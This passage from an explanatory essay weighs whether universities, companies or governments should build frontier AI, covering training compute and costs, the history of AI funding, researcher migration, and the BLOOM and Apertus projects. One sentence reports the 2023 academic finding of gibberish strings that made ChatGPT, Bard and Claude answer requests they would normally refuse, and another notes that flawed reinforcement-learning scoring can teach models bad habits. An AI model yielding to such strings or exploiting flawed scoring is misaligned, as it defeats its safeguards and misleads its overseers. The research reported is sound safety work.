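# Who should build frontier AI: universities, companies or governments

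## What a frontier model requires, and why the choice of builder is disputed

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at a given time. The best-known families are Claude, GPT and Gemini, all built by private companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google). Universities started the field, largely on public money, but they no longer build frontier models. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI*, a Stanford University policy brief (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024), reports that by late 2024 no university could build a system on a par with industry's. Governments pay for research, buy finished models and write rules for them, but they have trained few notable models themselves. Some researchers think this division of labour is a mistake and want a different kind of institution to build frontier models. Whether they are right depends partly on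 the resources needed to build one.

### Parameters, tokens and operations

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for each token that might come next. A token is a fragment of text, in English about three quarters of a word on average. The function's adjustable numbers are called parameters, and a large model has billions of them or more. During a training run, computers feed the model text, compare its predictions with the token that followed, and adjust every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The final values of the parameters are the model's weights, though people use the two terms interchangeably. The weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model.

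Engineers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed, usually abbreviated FLOP. A rule of thumb gives it from two quantities:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from counting the work per parameter per token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, so two operations. Working backwards through the function to find out how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, so four more. (Many recent models use only some of their parameters on any given token. For those, N counts the parameters in use.)

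The larger version of Apertus, a model built by Swiss public institutions, has about 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. For a model of that size, the rule gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Fifteen trillion tokens is roughly 11 trillion words, as much text as more than 100 million books. No library holds that much text in usable form, so builders gather most of it from the web. Copyright and privacy law limit what each kind of builder can copy.

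Estimating how many chips a training run needs, and what it costs, requires knowing how fast a chip works. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI processor of the past few years, can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second, and real training runs reach only a fraction of that. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a fraction between 15 and 35 per cent for the main phase of training and a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25 per cent and $2, the example run takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs around $14 million. Ten thousand chips would finish it in a month. Harvard bought 384 H100s in 2023, which Klyman and colleagues count among the largest academic purchases at the time. Those chips would take just over two years to finish the same run.

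Frontier training runs are much larger. Outsiders mostly had to guess how much larger until December 2026, because laboratories usually keep the number secret for competitive reasons (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). That month, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports from Kaplan's post that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. That upper limit is about sixteen times the example above. On the same assumptions, a run of that size would take about 110 million chip-hours, cost about $225 million, and occupy Harvard's 384 chips for 33 years.

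"Most" leaves room for exceptions. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) worried about what the figure meant for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute, and one commenter pointed out that Anthropic's very largest models could still lie above the line. Other companies' models probably do. Our World in Data, drawing on the database of the research group Epoch AI, gives the highest current estimate as about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That is an outsider's estimate, and Anthropic had complained that outsiders were setting its own figures too high. About half of the notable models in the database, including many of the newest leading ones, have no figure. It seems safe to say that a frontier run in 2026 takes between several times 10^25 and 10^27 operations, but it is hard to be much more precise.

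### What the final run leaves out

These numbers look small next to the companies' data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, about the output of two large nuclear reactors and the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s. If all those chips could work on one job, they would finish a run of 10^26 operations in under three days. Serving customers takes up part of the capacity, but the gap is mostly due to the long search that companies carry out before the final run that produces the released model.

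Before the final training run, researchers test ideas at small scale and then at larger scale to see which still work. They also use existing models to write synthetic training data, and train models that the company never releases. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and Denain and Wu estimate that the final runs of its released models accounted for 9.6 per cent of it. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that had to disclose their spending when they listed in Hong Kong, they put the shares at 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. These estimates are very uncertain, especially for MiniMax, where one poorly documented video model makes up about 40 per cent of the estimated training cost. They also measure dollars rather than computing operations. Final runs could account for a larger share of operations, because they use chips more efficiently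 than experiments do. Still, all three companies spent most of their research compute budgets on work other than final runs, despite being very different in size and based in two countries.

The final training run can shrink while the total compute used to develop a model grows. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute overall once experiments are included.

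The formula C ≈ 6ND also omits later training, because it covers only pretraining, the phase in which the model learns to predict text. Later training is chiefly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the computer adjusts the model's parameters towards the attempts that score well. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly identical scores on text prediction but reached 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's figure of 10^26 includes this later training, according to a clarification that backslashN passes on from Sam McCandlish, another of the company's founders. The figure does not include the experiments.

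Building a frontier model requires skilled engineers as well as chips. They write the code that splits one computation over thousands of processors, restart it when hardware fails, filter the text and remove duplicates, and build the tasks used in reinforcement learning. Anthropic has several thousand of these task environments, and a scoring flaw in even one can teach a model bad habits, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). People who do this work well are scarce. Epoch AI describes enormous pay packages and reports that Mark Zuckerberg hand-delivered soup to researchers he was trying to hire for Meta.

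A new builder would have to budget for much more than one training run. Suppose a ministry or a group of universities set aside $225 million for a run of 10^26 operations. If the final run is between a tenth and a quarter of research compute, as at the three companies, the whole research programme would cost between $1 billion and $2.3 billion, before salaries. These costs would also recur. Josh You found in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Using the company's share-sale filing, Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, puts its compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.9 billion, with less than a third spent on serving customers.

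A builder content to stay behind the leaders could in theory spend less money, because it can learn from them which ideas work and skip much of the search. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this. MiniMax, which by Anthropic's account had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to learn from, put a larger share of its compute into final runs than OpenAI. Z.ai did not clearly do so, and three companies are too few to settle the question. According to 机器之心's summary, Kaplan thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations, though compute would remain perhaps the most important resource for the research behind it. If that is right, the barrier to entry is shifting from one enormous run, which a government could fund with a single grant, to a standing research programme that needs continuing funding.

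### The argument for another kind of builder

The case against the present arrangement is usually about incentives as much as money. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Universities reward new ideas and publications. Frontier models need large teams doing repetitive engineering, so universities are badly suited to building them.
2. Companies reward returns that they can capture. They therefore supply too little openness, too little safety research and too little work for which no market exists.
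3. So frontier models need another institution to build them, perhaps a government project.

Klyman and colleagues make much of this case in print, though not all of it. On the first step they are explicit. A professor leading a few graduate students cannot match the pace and scale of industrial research, they write, and universities would have to change how they assign credit, award tenure and share out resources before large collaborations made sense for the people in them. They take up the second step only in part. Their complaint is that industry is concentrated in a few firms and tied to short product cycles, whereas academics can follow ideas with no immediate commercial use. They do not try to show that companies underinvest in safety. And where the third step suggests one government project, they ask for a new generation of government-backed academic institutions, citing the Los Alamos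 and Lawrence Livermore laboratories as precedents. (All the authors worked or studied at Stanford, which would presumably be a candidate for the money.)

The argument's first premise is open to doubt because two explanations fit the same facts. Universities may build no frontier models because their rewards point elsewhere, or because they cannot afford the chips. Tenure rules make little difference to a university with 384 processors. Particle physics suggests that academics will do large-scale, repetitive engineering when someone pays for the machine. Klyman and colleagues cite CERN and Fermilab, where very large teams share both the equipment and the credit. But governments set up CERN, which is not a university, because no single university could do the job, so the example supports the argument's third step about as much as it weakens the first premise.

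Anthropic's disclosure provides limited evidence both for and against the second premise. Laboratories had kept their training compute secret because rivals could use the information, as the premise predicts. Yet Anthropic published its figures, and McCandlish conceded that this put the company at a competitive disadvantage, IT之家 reports. He also restated its support for lowering a legal threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, a change he expected to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Companies therefore do sometimes choose openness against their own commercial interest, but judging whether they provide too little requires an estimate of how much would be enough. Standard economics also predicts that firms will underinvest in exploratory research if rivals can copy what works, but OpenAI put around nine tenths of its 2024 research compute into something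 other than final training runs. The shortfall, if there is one, is probably in particular kinds of work that nobody will pay for, so total research spending is a poor measure of it.

Even if universities and companies are both unsuitable builders, it does not follow that governments are suitable. A government project would have its own incentives, from budget cycles, secrecy and the wish to beat a rival state, and these need the same scrutiny. The problems could also be addressed without a new builder if universities reorganised, or if governments paid or required companies to do the work they neglect.

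### Able, safe or legitimate

People who disagree about which institution should build frontier AI are often answering different questions. Some ask which is most able to reach the frontier and stay there. Others ask which is safest, meaning that its models are least likely to cause serious harm through accident, misuse or haste. Still others ask which is most legitimate, meaning that the people whose lives the technology changes have good reason to accept its authority, usually because they can hold it to account.

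The builder most able to train a frontier model may not be the most accountable or the safest. A company may have the chips and the engineers but answer mainly to its shareholders. An elected government has a better claim to decide on the public's behalf, but voters would find it hard to check a secret defence programme. A university that publishes everything helps others find faults, but nobody can recall published weights once someone misuses them. Safety and ability can also conflict within a single firm. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories commit to limits on how far their models advance until they can better understand and monitor them. A laboratory that kept to such a limit would, for a while, be deliberately less able than it could be. Kaplan welcomed the idea but disputed the choice of measure.

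The numbered argument switches between these senses. Its first premise is about ability, and its second is about safety and public benefit. The government project in its conclusion appeals to many people because they see it as legitimate, but neither premise is about legitimacy. Klyman and colleagues want "a public option for safe and trustworthy AI", which covers both safety and legitimacy, but their most detailed evidence (chips, salaries, investment) is about who is able to build frontier AI.

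## How AI research moved from publicly funded universities to companies

The term "artificial intelligence" comes from the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College. The Rockefeller Foundation funded the workshop. Two of its four organisers, John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, were academics, and the other two were Nathaniel Rochester of IBM and Claude Shannon of Bell Labs. Companies took part from the beginning, but for most of the next fifty years governments funded most of the research and universities did most of it.

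### ARPA and the university laboratories

The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) was the field's main American funder. The Defense Department had set it up in 1958 after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. In 1963 ARPA gave MIT $2.2 million for Project MAC, a computing programme that included Minsky's AI group, and it continued to pay about $3 million a year into the 1970s. It made similar grants to McCarthy's new laboratory at Stanford and to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's group at Carnegie Mellon. J. C. R. Licklider, who ran the agency's computing office, preferred to fund able people rather than defined projects, so the professors largely chose their own problems. Ownership was rarely an issue because the laboratories published their results and shared their programs freely.

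This arrangement depended on the goodwill of a few officials. In late 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the military from funding research that was not directly related to a specific military function. ARPA began to ask for results on a schedule. From 1971 to 1976 it spent about $15 million on computer programs to understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system met the target, but it ran slowly and handled only sentences with a restricted grammar, and the agency declined to pay for a follow-up.

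In Britain, the cuts followed a report by James Lighthill, an applied mathematician from outside the field. The Science Research Council, which funded university research, had asked him to review AI and published his report in 1973. Lighthill saw value in industrial automation and in computer models of the brain, but thought the work meant to connect them, chiefly on general-purpose robots, had been disappointing. Programs that solved toy problems failed on real ones because the number of possibilities to search grew too quickly. The council cut its support, and only a few British universities, including Edinburgh, continued AI research on any scale.

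Corporate laboratories also did original work on AI throughout this period, because their owners had unusually secure incomes. AT&T, which owned Bell Labs, had a regulated monopoly on most American telephone service and could recover research costs through its charges. A 1956 antitrust settlement also required AT&T to license its existing patents to other firms, so it had less reason than most companies to keep its science secret. IBM dominated computing and could fund long-term research. Both companies published much of their science while owning the resulting products. At IBM, Arthur Samuel wrote a program that learned to play draughts, and from the 1970s Frederick Jelinek's group built speech recognisers on statistical models that predicted the next word, distant ancestors of today's language models. At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun's group trained neural networks, the family of functions that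 includes language models, to read handwritten digits. By the late 1990s, machines using these networks read more than a tenth of the cheques written in the United States.

They also recruited from universities. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, grew out of a machine that graduate students had built at Carnegie Mellon before IBM hired them. (People left IBM for better pay too. Two of Jelinek's best-known colleagues went to a hedge fund in 1993.)

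### Two government programmes of the 1980s

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry opened a research institute in Tokyo and gave it ten years to invent a "fifth generation" of computers. These machines were meant to reason by logical inference over large stores of knowledge, hold conversations and translate between languages. The ministry paid about ¥54 billion, roughly $400 million at the 1992 exchange rate. Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC and other electronics companies lent the institute researchers and built the hardware. The engineers produced parallel machines, with up to several hundred processors, that ran logic programs quickly. But the conversation and translation never came close to the planners' promises, and ordinary workstations improved so fast that few customers wanted a special machine. In 1992 the ministry offered the software free to anyone, including foreigners.

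The United States replied with the Strategic Computing Initiative. Between 1983 and 1993 DARPA spent about $1 billion on it, on top of its usual computing budget. At today's prices that is perhaps $2.5 billion to $3 billion, less than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. DARPA organised the programme around three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an electronic co-pilot and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. It paid universities for much of the underlying research and defence contractors to assemble the parts. Martin Marietta's vehicle followed a road near Denver at walking pace in 1985 and went faster later, but it handled shadows and changing light badly, and DARPA abandoned it before 1990. Carnegie Mellon got further with its own vans, and in 1989 a small neural network learned to steer one of them. By the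 early 1990s DARPA had turned to high-performance computing in general and largely dropped the goal of machine intelligence.

Neither programme reached its main goal, and opponents of a government AI project can fairly cite both. But private investors backed much the same approach, and it failed for them too. Symbolics, a company founded in 1980 by members of MIT's AI laboratory, hired away many of the laboratory's best programmers to build special computers for AI. The market for such machines collapsed in 1987. The problem was probably less the source of the money than the technique, which relied on people writing down rules and facts by hand. DARPA's managers were cutting AI work by the late 1980s, about when the private market collapsed, so a government project can change course. But nothing forces it to, and the Japanese institute kept to its plan for the full ten years and then ran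 for another two.

### AlexNet and the hiring of university groups

Neural networks were unfashionable for most of the 1990s and 2000s, and some of their most persistent support came from Canada. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which is largely publicly funded, backed a small programme led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a neural network called AlexNet in an annual contest to name the objects in photographs. AlexNet had five guesses per image and missed the right answer with all five for 15.3 per cent of the images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up.

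AlexNet was a university project in almost every respect. Its training photographs came from ImageNet, a labelled collection that Fei-Fei Li's team had built at Princeton and Stanford and that other researchers could download. Krizhevsky trained the network for five to six days on two Nvidia graphics cards made for video games, which cost about $500 each. Even at full speed, the two cards could have performed only about 1.6 × 10^18 operations in that time. A training run near today's frontier uses about 10^26 operations, roughly sixty million times as many.

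Hinton and his two students then formed a company with no products and auctioned it. Google bought it for $44 million and hired all three. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, a summary of recent research on AI careers, treats this 2013 sale as the start of a wider shift of AI research towards large technology firms. Facebook hired LeCun the same year, though he kept his professorship at New York University. In 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that employed many recent academics. A year later the taxi company Uber hired about forty people from a single robotics centre at Carnegie Mellon. Public money had paid for much of these researchers' training and early work, but companies now owned most of the research they went on to produce.

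At first companies still gave many results away. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design underlying nearly all large language models, and in 2018 Google released a transformer called BERT for anyone to download. Researchers who could not train such a model could now study one, and academics took it up at once. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) counted 65 papers, about 3 per cent of the total, that studied or used BERT-type models at the 2021 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences.

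As models grew, companies became more secretive. OpenAI, which had begun as a nonprofit, built GPT-3 in 2020 with 175 billion parameters and let outsiders use it only through a controlled service. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the model's size and training compute. By then companies were supplying ideas as well as hardware, so the familiar view that companies apply what universities discover no longer described the field very well. *Who is leading in AI?*, a comparison of companies' publications, citations and training runs, credits Google, OpenAI and Meta with a large fraction of the algorithmic innovations behind large language models.

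### Counting models and papers

Besiroglu and colleagues tried to measure when the change happened. They took 650 notable machine learning models (highly cited, historically important or the best of their time at some task) and picked out the quarter that used the most training compute relative to other models of the same period. Academic laboratories built about 65 per cent of these large models in the early 2010s and about 10 per cent in the early 2020s. Teams drawn only from industry have dominated since 2017 and built about 81 per cent in 2022. Joint teams of academics and industry researchers have built roughly a fifth since 2012, and the paper suggests that some of these collaborations were a route for academics into company jobs. Because the cut-off moves with the times, the decline measures academics' falling share of the models that were large for their period.

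The MIT researchers Neil Thompson and Nur Ahmed found that industry produced 96 per cent of the largest AI models in 2021, up from 11 per cent in 2010, according to a summary by MIT Sloan. They ranked models by number of parameters, which is only a rough guide to training compute or ability. Industry models were also 29 times larger on average than academic ones, and industry, alone or with academic partners, held the lead on benchmarks 91 per cent of the time. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose more gradually, from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. That share overstates how much of the research companies did, because it would include a paper by nine professors and one Google engineer.

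Companies built 87 of the 95 notable AI models that appeared in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Epoch AI's list of such models. Companies and universities built another 5 together, academics built 1 on their own, and other kinds of organisation built 2. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba accounted for 42 of the 95. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the models, and only 4 came with fully open-source code.

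Epoch AI's staff choose the models on the list by hand, using criteria much like those of Besiroglu and colleagues, and their choices can favour industry in several ways. The index used a copy of the list from February 2026, and Epoch AI still adds older models, so academic models from 2025 may join the list later as their citations build up. Curators are also more likely to notice a release that a company has advertised. Each release counts separately, so a firm that puts out many versions of one model raises industry's total. Even if the curators had overlooked twenty academic models from 2025, though, industry would have built about three quarters of the models on the corrected list for that year. The bias matters more for small specialised models than for frontier ones, because a university could hardly train a frontier model without anyone noticing.

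Universities still write most AI papers. Stanford HAI credits academia with 68.1 per cent of AI publications in 2024 and industry with 11.5 per cent, excluding papers with unknown affiliations. Papers from industry alone made up 19 of the hundred most-cited AI papers of 2022, but only 6 of the hundred most-cited of 2024. This drop is more likely to mean that companies publish less of their best work than that their research got much worse, since their models pulled ahead over the same period. The 2024 count may change because citations to recent papers are still accumulating.

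*Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that academic and industry researchers in every major subfield of AI write far fewer papers together than they would if authors teamed up at random. Academics have always tended to write with other academics, so this finding alone does not show that expensive computing caused the separation.

### Counting people

Counts of AI researchers depend heavily on the method used to identify them. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2021) traced careers through the affiliations printed on 786,118 AI papers from 2000 to 2020. Of the 60,701 people whose careers could be traced for at least five years, 89 per cent had stayed in academia, 3 per cent had worked only in industry and 8 per cent had moved from academia to industry. Some people moved the other way, but more moved to companies,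 and the gap was growing.

Those figures suggest a modest move to industry, but Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) found a much larger one. They linked publication records to US Census Bureau data on employers and earnings, which let them follow 42,000 AI researchers whether or not they kept publishing. The share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019. The two studies cover different countries, which explains some of the gap. Most of the rest probably comes from people who stop publishing when they join a company, because a method that finds people through their papers will miss many of them. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, academics who moved to industry permanently wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year afterwards and took out 530 per cent more patents.

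Jurowetzki and colleagues studied which researchers leave academia, using a survival model, which estimates the chance that a researcher still in academia will move in a given year. With only basic controls, publishing on deep learning (neural networks with many layers) had a coefficient of 0.568, which means that deep learning researchers were about 76 per cent more likely to move in any year than otherwise similar colleagues (e^0.568 ≈ 1.76). Once the model also controlled for citations, output and co-authors, the coefficient fell to 0.177, or about 19 per cent. Companies were apparently looking for influential people, many of whom worked on deep learning. The model cannot rule out the possibility that working on deep learning made them influential.

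They then paired each leaver with a similar researcher who stayed. Leavers rose by several percentile points in the yearly citation rankings after moving, then slipped back by about 0.7 points a year relative to the stayers, so the advantage disappeared after roughly a decade. The matching could not account for every possible difference between the pairs, such as ambition, but the pattern makes it hard to argue that companies simply ruin good researchers.

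New doctorates offer a more current measure. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) reported fears of a brain drain and put the share of AI-relevant PhDs taking private-sector jobs in 2023 at 70 per cent. The AI Index, on the other hand, suggests that the long drift into industry has reversed. Its figures for the United States and Canada come from the Taulbee Survey, a yearly survey of university computing departments:

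| New AI PhDs by first job | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 280 | 278 | 288 |
| Academia | 79 | 103 | 145 |
| All, including government | 362 | 388 | 442 |
| Industry's share | 77% | 72% | 65% |

Stanford HAI's own data show that the number of graduates going to industry was flat and industry's share fell by 12 percentage points, because academia took 66 of the 80 additional graduates. The chapter's summary mistakenly describes the share as flat. Academia's gain seems not to have lasted. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which runs the survey, has since published 2025 results for all computing doctorates, not only those in AI, in a fixed group of 63 academic units. Academia's share of US graduates with known jobs peaked at 40.1 per cent in 2024 and fell to 33.1 per cent in 2025, while industry's rose from 54.8 to 61.4 per cent. Industry therefore regained in one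 year most of the share it had lost since 2022. AI graduates might have behaved differently from the rest, but they are a large part of the total.

The survey also has gaps. About 73 per cent of American institutions respond on average, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), and in 2025 the departments that responded could not say where more than a quarter of their US graduates had gone. A first job in academia is also often temporary. In NCSES's *Computer and information sciences research doctorate recipients, postgraduation plans*, a US government table for 2024, 19.6 per cent of new doctorate recipients were going on to postdoctoral training and about 17 per cent had other academic jobs. Only about one in ten of all recipients had a post that could lead to tenure. Many of the 145 AI graduates who chose academia in 2024 may therefore be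 in industry within a few years. On this evidence, the rise looks more like a brief fluctuation than a return to academia.

### Why the work moved

Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry* attributes companies' advantage to better access to data, computing power and skilled people. Pay also helps explain how companies hired those people, and commercial demand helps explain why they bought the computers. The evidence supports some of these causes better than others.

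Proprietary data is the least supported explanation for the shift, at least for the early rise of large language models. Jurowetzki and colleagues list companies' data among the possible reasons, and it surely matters for products such as search and advertising, which depend on records of what users do. But AlexNet was trained on photographs collected by a university, and GPT-3 mostly on public web pages, which academics could have copied too. Records of how people use AI models may give companies a bigger advantage now that they have so many customers.

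Pay matters to individuals. Between 2001 and 2019, pay for the top 1 per cent of earners rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in industry, but only from $301,000 to $392,000 in academia, all in 2015 dollars. It is unclear from the Becker Friedman Institute's summary whether these figures are averages or thresholds for the group. People who left academia earned 63 per cent more than similar people who changed jobs within it. The summary dates the jump in top pay to around AlexNet and the faster departures to around the transformer, five years later. This delay suggests that money alone did not draw people out, but the evidence is weak because careers change slowly and two trends that rise together are hard to separate by their dates.

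Computing power is also hard to separate from pay because a researcher who joins a large company gets both. Jurowetzki and colleagues had no salary data and acknowledge that they could not tell whether researchers left for money or for computing power. Besiroglu and colleagues found that, across the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, a 10 per cent rise in compute-related words in abstracts was associated with a 1.73 per cent fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76 per cent. They also found that teams with industry members at NeurIPS in 2021 reported hardware five times as powerful as other teams'. These findings are consistent with cost pushing universities out, but companies also saw products to sell in language modelling, so the same correlation would appear if commercial demand were the cause.

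Commercial demand probably explains why companies were more willing than governments to pay for AI research as it became more expensive. By Thompson and Ahmed's figures, American civilian agencies allocated $1.5 billion to AI in 2021, about as much as Google's parent company had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. Governments could have spent more but chose not to. Commercial demand does not seem to be enough by itself, however, since in the 1980s Symbolics and its rivals also drew people out of universities, then collapsed when their machines failed to sell.

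Academic rewards cannot by themselves explain why academic laboratories' share of the largest models fell from about 65 per cent in the early 2010s to 10 per cent, because those rewards hardly changed. Professors already needed novel papers to get tenure in the early 2010s. But building a large model now takes much more work. When one student and two graphics cards were enough, the need for novel papers would not have held anyone back. It may matter now that large models need big engineering teams.

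A better test would give academics industrial amounts of compute without changing their pay or careers. The nearest case that Besiroglu and colleagues describe is ProtT5-XXL, a model of protein sequences that an academically led team trained on supercomputers at Oak Ridge, a US government laboratory. It was the largest self-supervised model (one that learns from raw data without human labels) they found from such a team, but it used less than 1 per cent of the compute behind industry's largest. The case shows that academics will build bigger models when they have access to more compute, but not whether they could run a frontier project.

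## Universities: what they reward and the models they have built

A frontier project needs dozens of people and thousands of chips for months, and much of the work is maintenance. Universities hire, promote and fund researchers under rules that suit smaller projects. Some academics have built large language models anyway, and their experience suggests that a few of those rules matter much more than the rest.

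### Credit, money and machine time

Academics earn credit mainly by publishing papers. In computer science, the first author gets most of the credit, the last is usually the professor who supervised the work, and those in between get little. This is tolerable for a paper with four authors, but a large training run also needs people to remove duplicate documents from trillions of tokens and to restart the job when it fails at night. A hiring committee that sees one of these people's names in the middle of a long author list cannot easily tell what they did. The work may also be too ordinary to publish separately. A good training run consists largely of minor improvements, and Besiroglu and colleagues point out that minor improvements in a well-explored area interest companies but offer academics less of the novelty they look for.

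Doctoral students do much of the daily work in university laboratories. A doctorate lasts about four years in much of Europe and five or six in the United States, and each student must produce their own thesis. A model that takes eighteen months to plan, train and document uses up much of that time and may fail. Students who learn the training software graduate soon afterwards, and their successors have to learn it again.

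Research grants are small by the standards of AI companies. The US National Science Foundation's ordinary small grants for computing research are worth up to $600,000 over three years, and most applicants get nothing. At $2 per chip-hour, a full grant would buy 300,000 chip-hours. Training the larger version of Apertus took about twenty times that. A professor could in theory combine twenty grants, but would have to win each one in a separate competition with a proposal for different new research.

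Universities also have few permanent jobs for engineers. Besiroglu and colleagues describe running large clusters as a separate discipline that requires dedicated staff, whereas individuals or small teams do most doctoral research in machine learning. A department that hires an engineer often pays the salary from a grant, so the job ends when the grant does.

Public supercomputing centres do employ such engineers and own thousands of chips, but they serve hundreds of projects. Committees award machine time by competition, often for a year at a time, and scheduling software typically stops any job after a day or so to let others run. A frontier training run needs thousands of chips continuously for months, with spares to replace any that fail.

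These rules work well for other kinds of research. Academics don't need to produce a product, so they can spend decades on an idea that few people believe in, as Hinton did with neural networks. They can also publish the flaws they find in a company's model. In 2023 researchers at Carnegie Mellon and the Center for AI Safety used small downloadable models to find strings of apparent gibberish that made ChatGPT, Bard and Claude answer requests they would normally refuse. Some academic ideas cost little to develop and save companies a lot of money. FlashAttention, a faster way to do the transformer's central calculation, came from Stanford and the University at Buffalo in 2022, and most large developers now use it or something derived from it. Universities also train most of the people the companies hire. Academics can do all this without building a frontier model, although they need access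 to someone else's to scrutinize it. Besiroglu and colleagues would therefore give academics more public computing time, but mainly for safety, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and models that have no market.

### BLOOM

Besiroglu and colleagues counted 23 models with over a billion parameters for 2022. Companies alone built 16 of them, and academic institutions alone built one. BLOOM, the best-known public model of that year, was a collaboration between a company, researchers and public agencies. Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, coordinated a year-long workshop called BigScience, and more than 1,000 researchers from over 60 countries took part, mostly as volunteers. French public agencies contributed computing time worth about €3 million on Jean Zay, a supercomputer near Paris, where the team trained BLOOM on 384 Nvidia chips for three and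 a half months. The model had 176 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3, and covered 46 human languages.

Other researchers admired the organisation and openness of the project more than the model. On HELM, a broad set of mostly English tests from Stanford, BLOOM scored below both GPT-3, by then two years old, and a similar-sized model from Meta. One reason was that only about 30 per cent of its training text was English. Another was that the team had planned for about two training tokens per parameter, the normal ratio at the time. In March 2022, the month the run began, DeepMind published evidence that about twenty would make better use of the same compute. A company with its own chips could have restarted with a smaller model, but BigScience had a fixed allocation of machine time and a fixed end date.

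### How the Swiss built Apertus

Apertus, first released in September 2025, had a much larger machine and a smaller, more settled team. It is fully open, meaning its builders published the weights, the training code and the means to rebuild the training data. The two Swiss federal institutes of technology, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) lists 102 people: three leaders, a core team of 17, 70 other contributors and 12 advisers, two of them from a law firm. The team trained two versions, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, each on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, after removing text from websites that had opted out of AI crawling.

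The team dealt with the problem of credit partly by splitting up the project. The report lists about twenty papers on parts of the work, such as text filtering, the measurement of memorisation and the mathematical functions inside the model. A student could therefore be one of 102 names on the model and also the first author of a paper about a component. The team used several of these inventions in Apertus. One was AdEMAMix, a procedure for adjusting the model's parameters that a contributor had helped to develop and nobody had used on such a large language model. In a trial with 3 billion parameters, a model with AdEMAMix and the other changes needed 30 to 40 per cent fewer tokens than a standard design to reach the same prediction error. The academic preference for new methods therefore probably made Apertus cheaper to train.

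Credit for the model as a whole is still awkward. The report lists people alphabetically within each group, using first names for the core team. The Association for Computational Linguistics published a version at its 2026 conference, so the work now counts as a paper at a leading venue. But scholars cite that paper, too, as Hernández-Cano (2026), because the first name Alejandro comes first alphabetically.

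CSCS changed its usual practice for the training run. Its Alps supercomputer has 10,752 Nvidia chips, and training the 70-billion-parameter model used between 2,048 and 4,096 of them. The centre set up a separate queue for the project, kept spare machines ready, raised the time limit on jobs to 48 hours and put off software updates. Each job queued the next one before it ended. Thirteen of the 70 contributors worked at CSCS, so the project had the engineers that university departments lack.

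At first the speed of training varied wildly, because the storage system was too slow and a fault in Nvidia's driver software kept interrupting some processors. A bug in the Linux operating system also crashed whole machines. The team fixed these faults but still expected something to fail every few hours, so the software saved a copy of the model every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed. The team also tried storing numbers in a less precise format called FP8, which made training 26 per cent faster. But after about 300 billion tokens the model's error jumped, and the engineers went back to an earlier copy.

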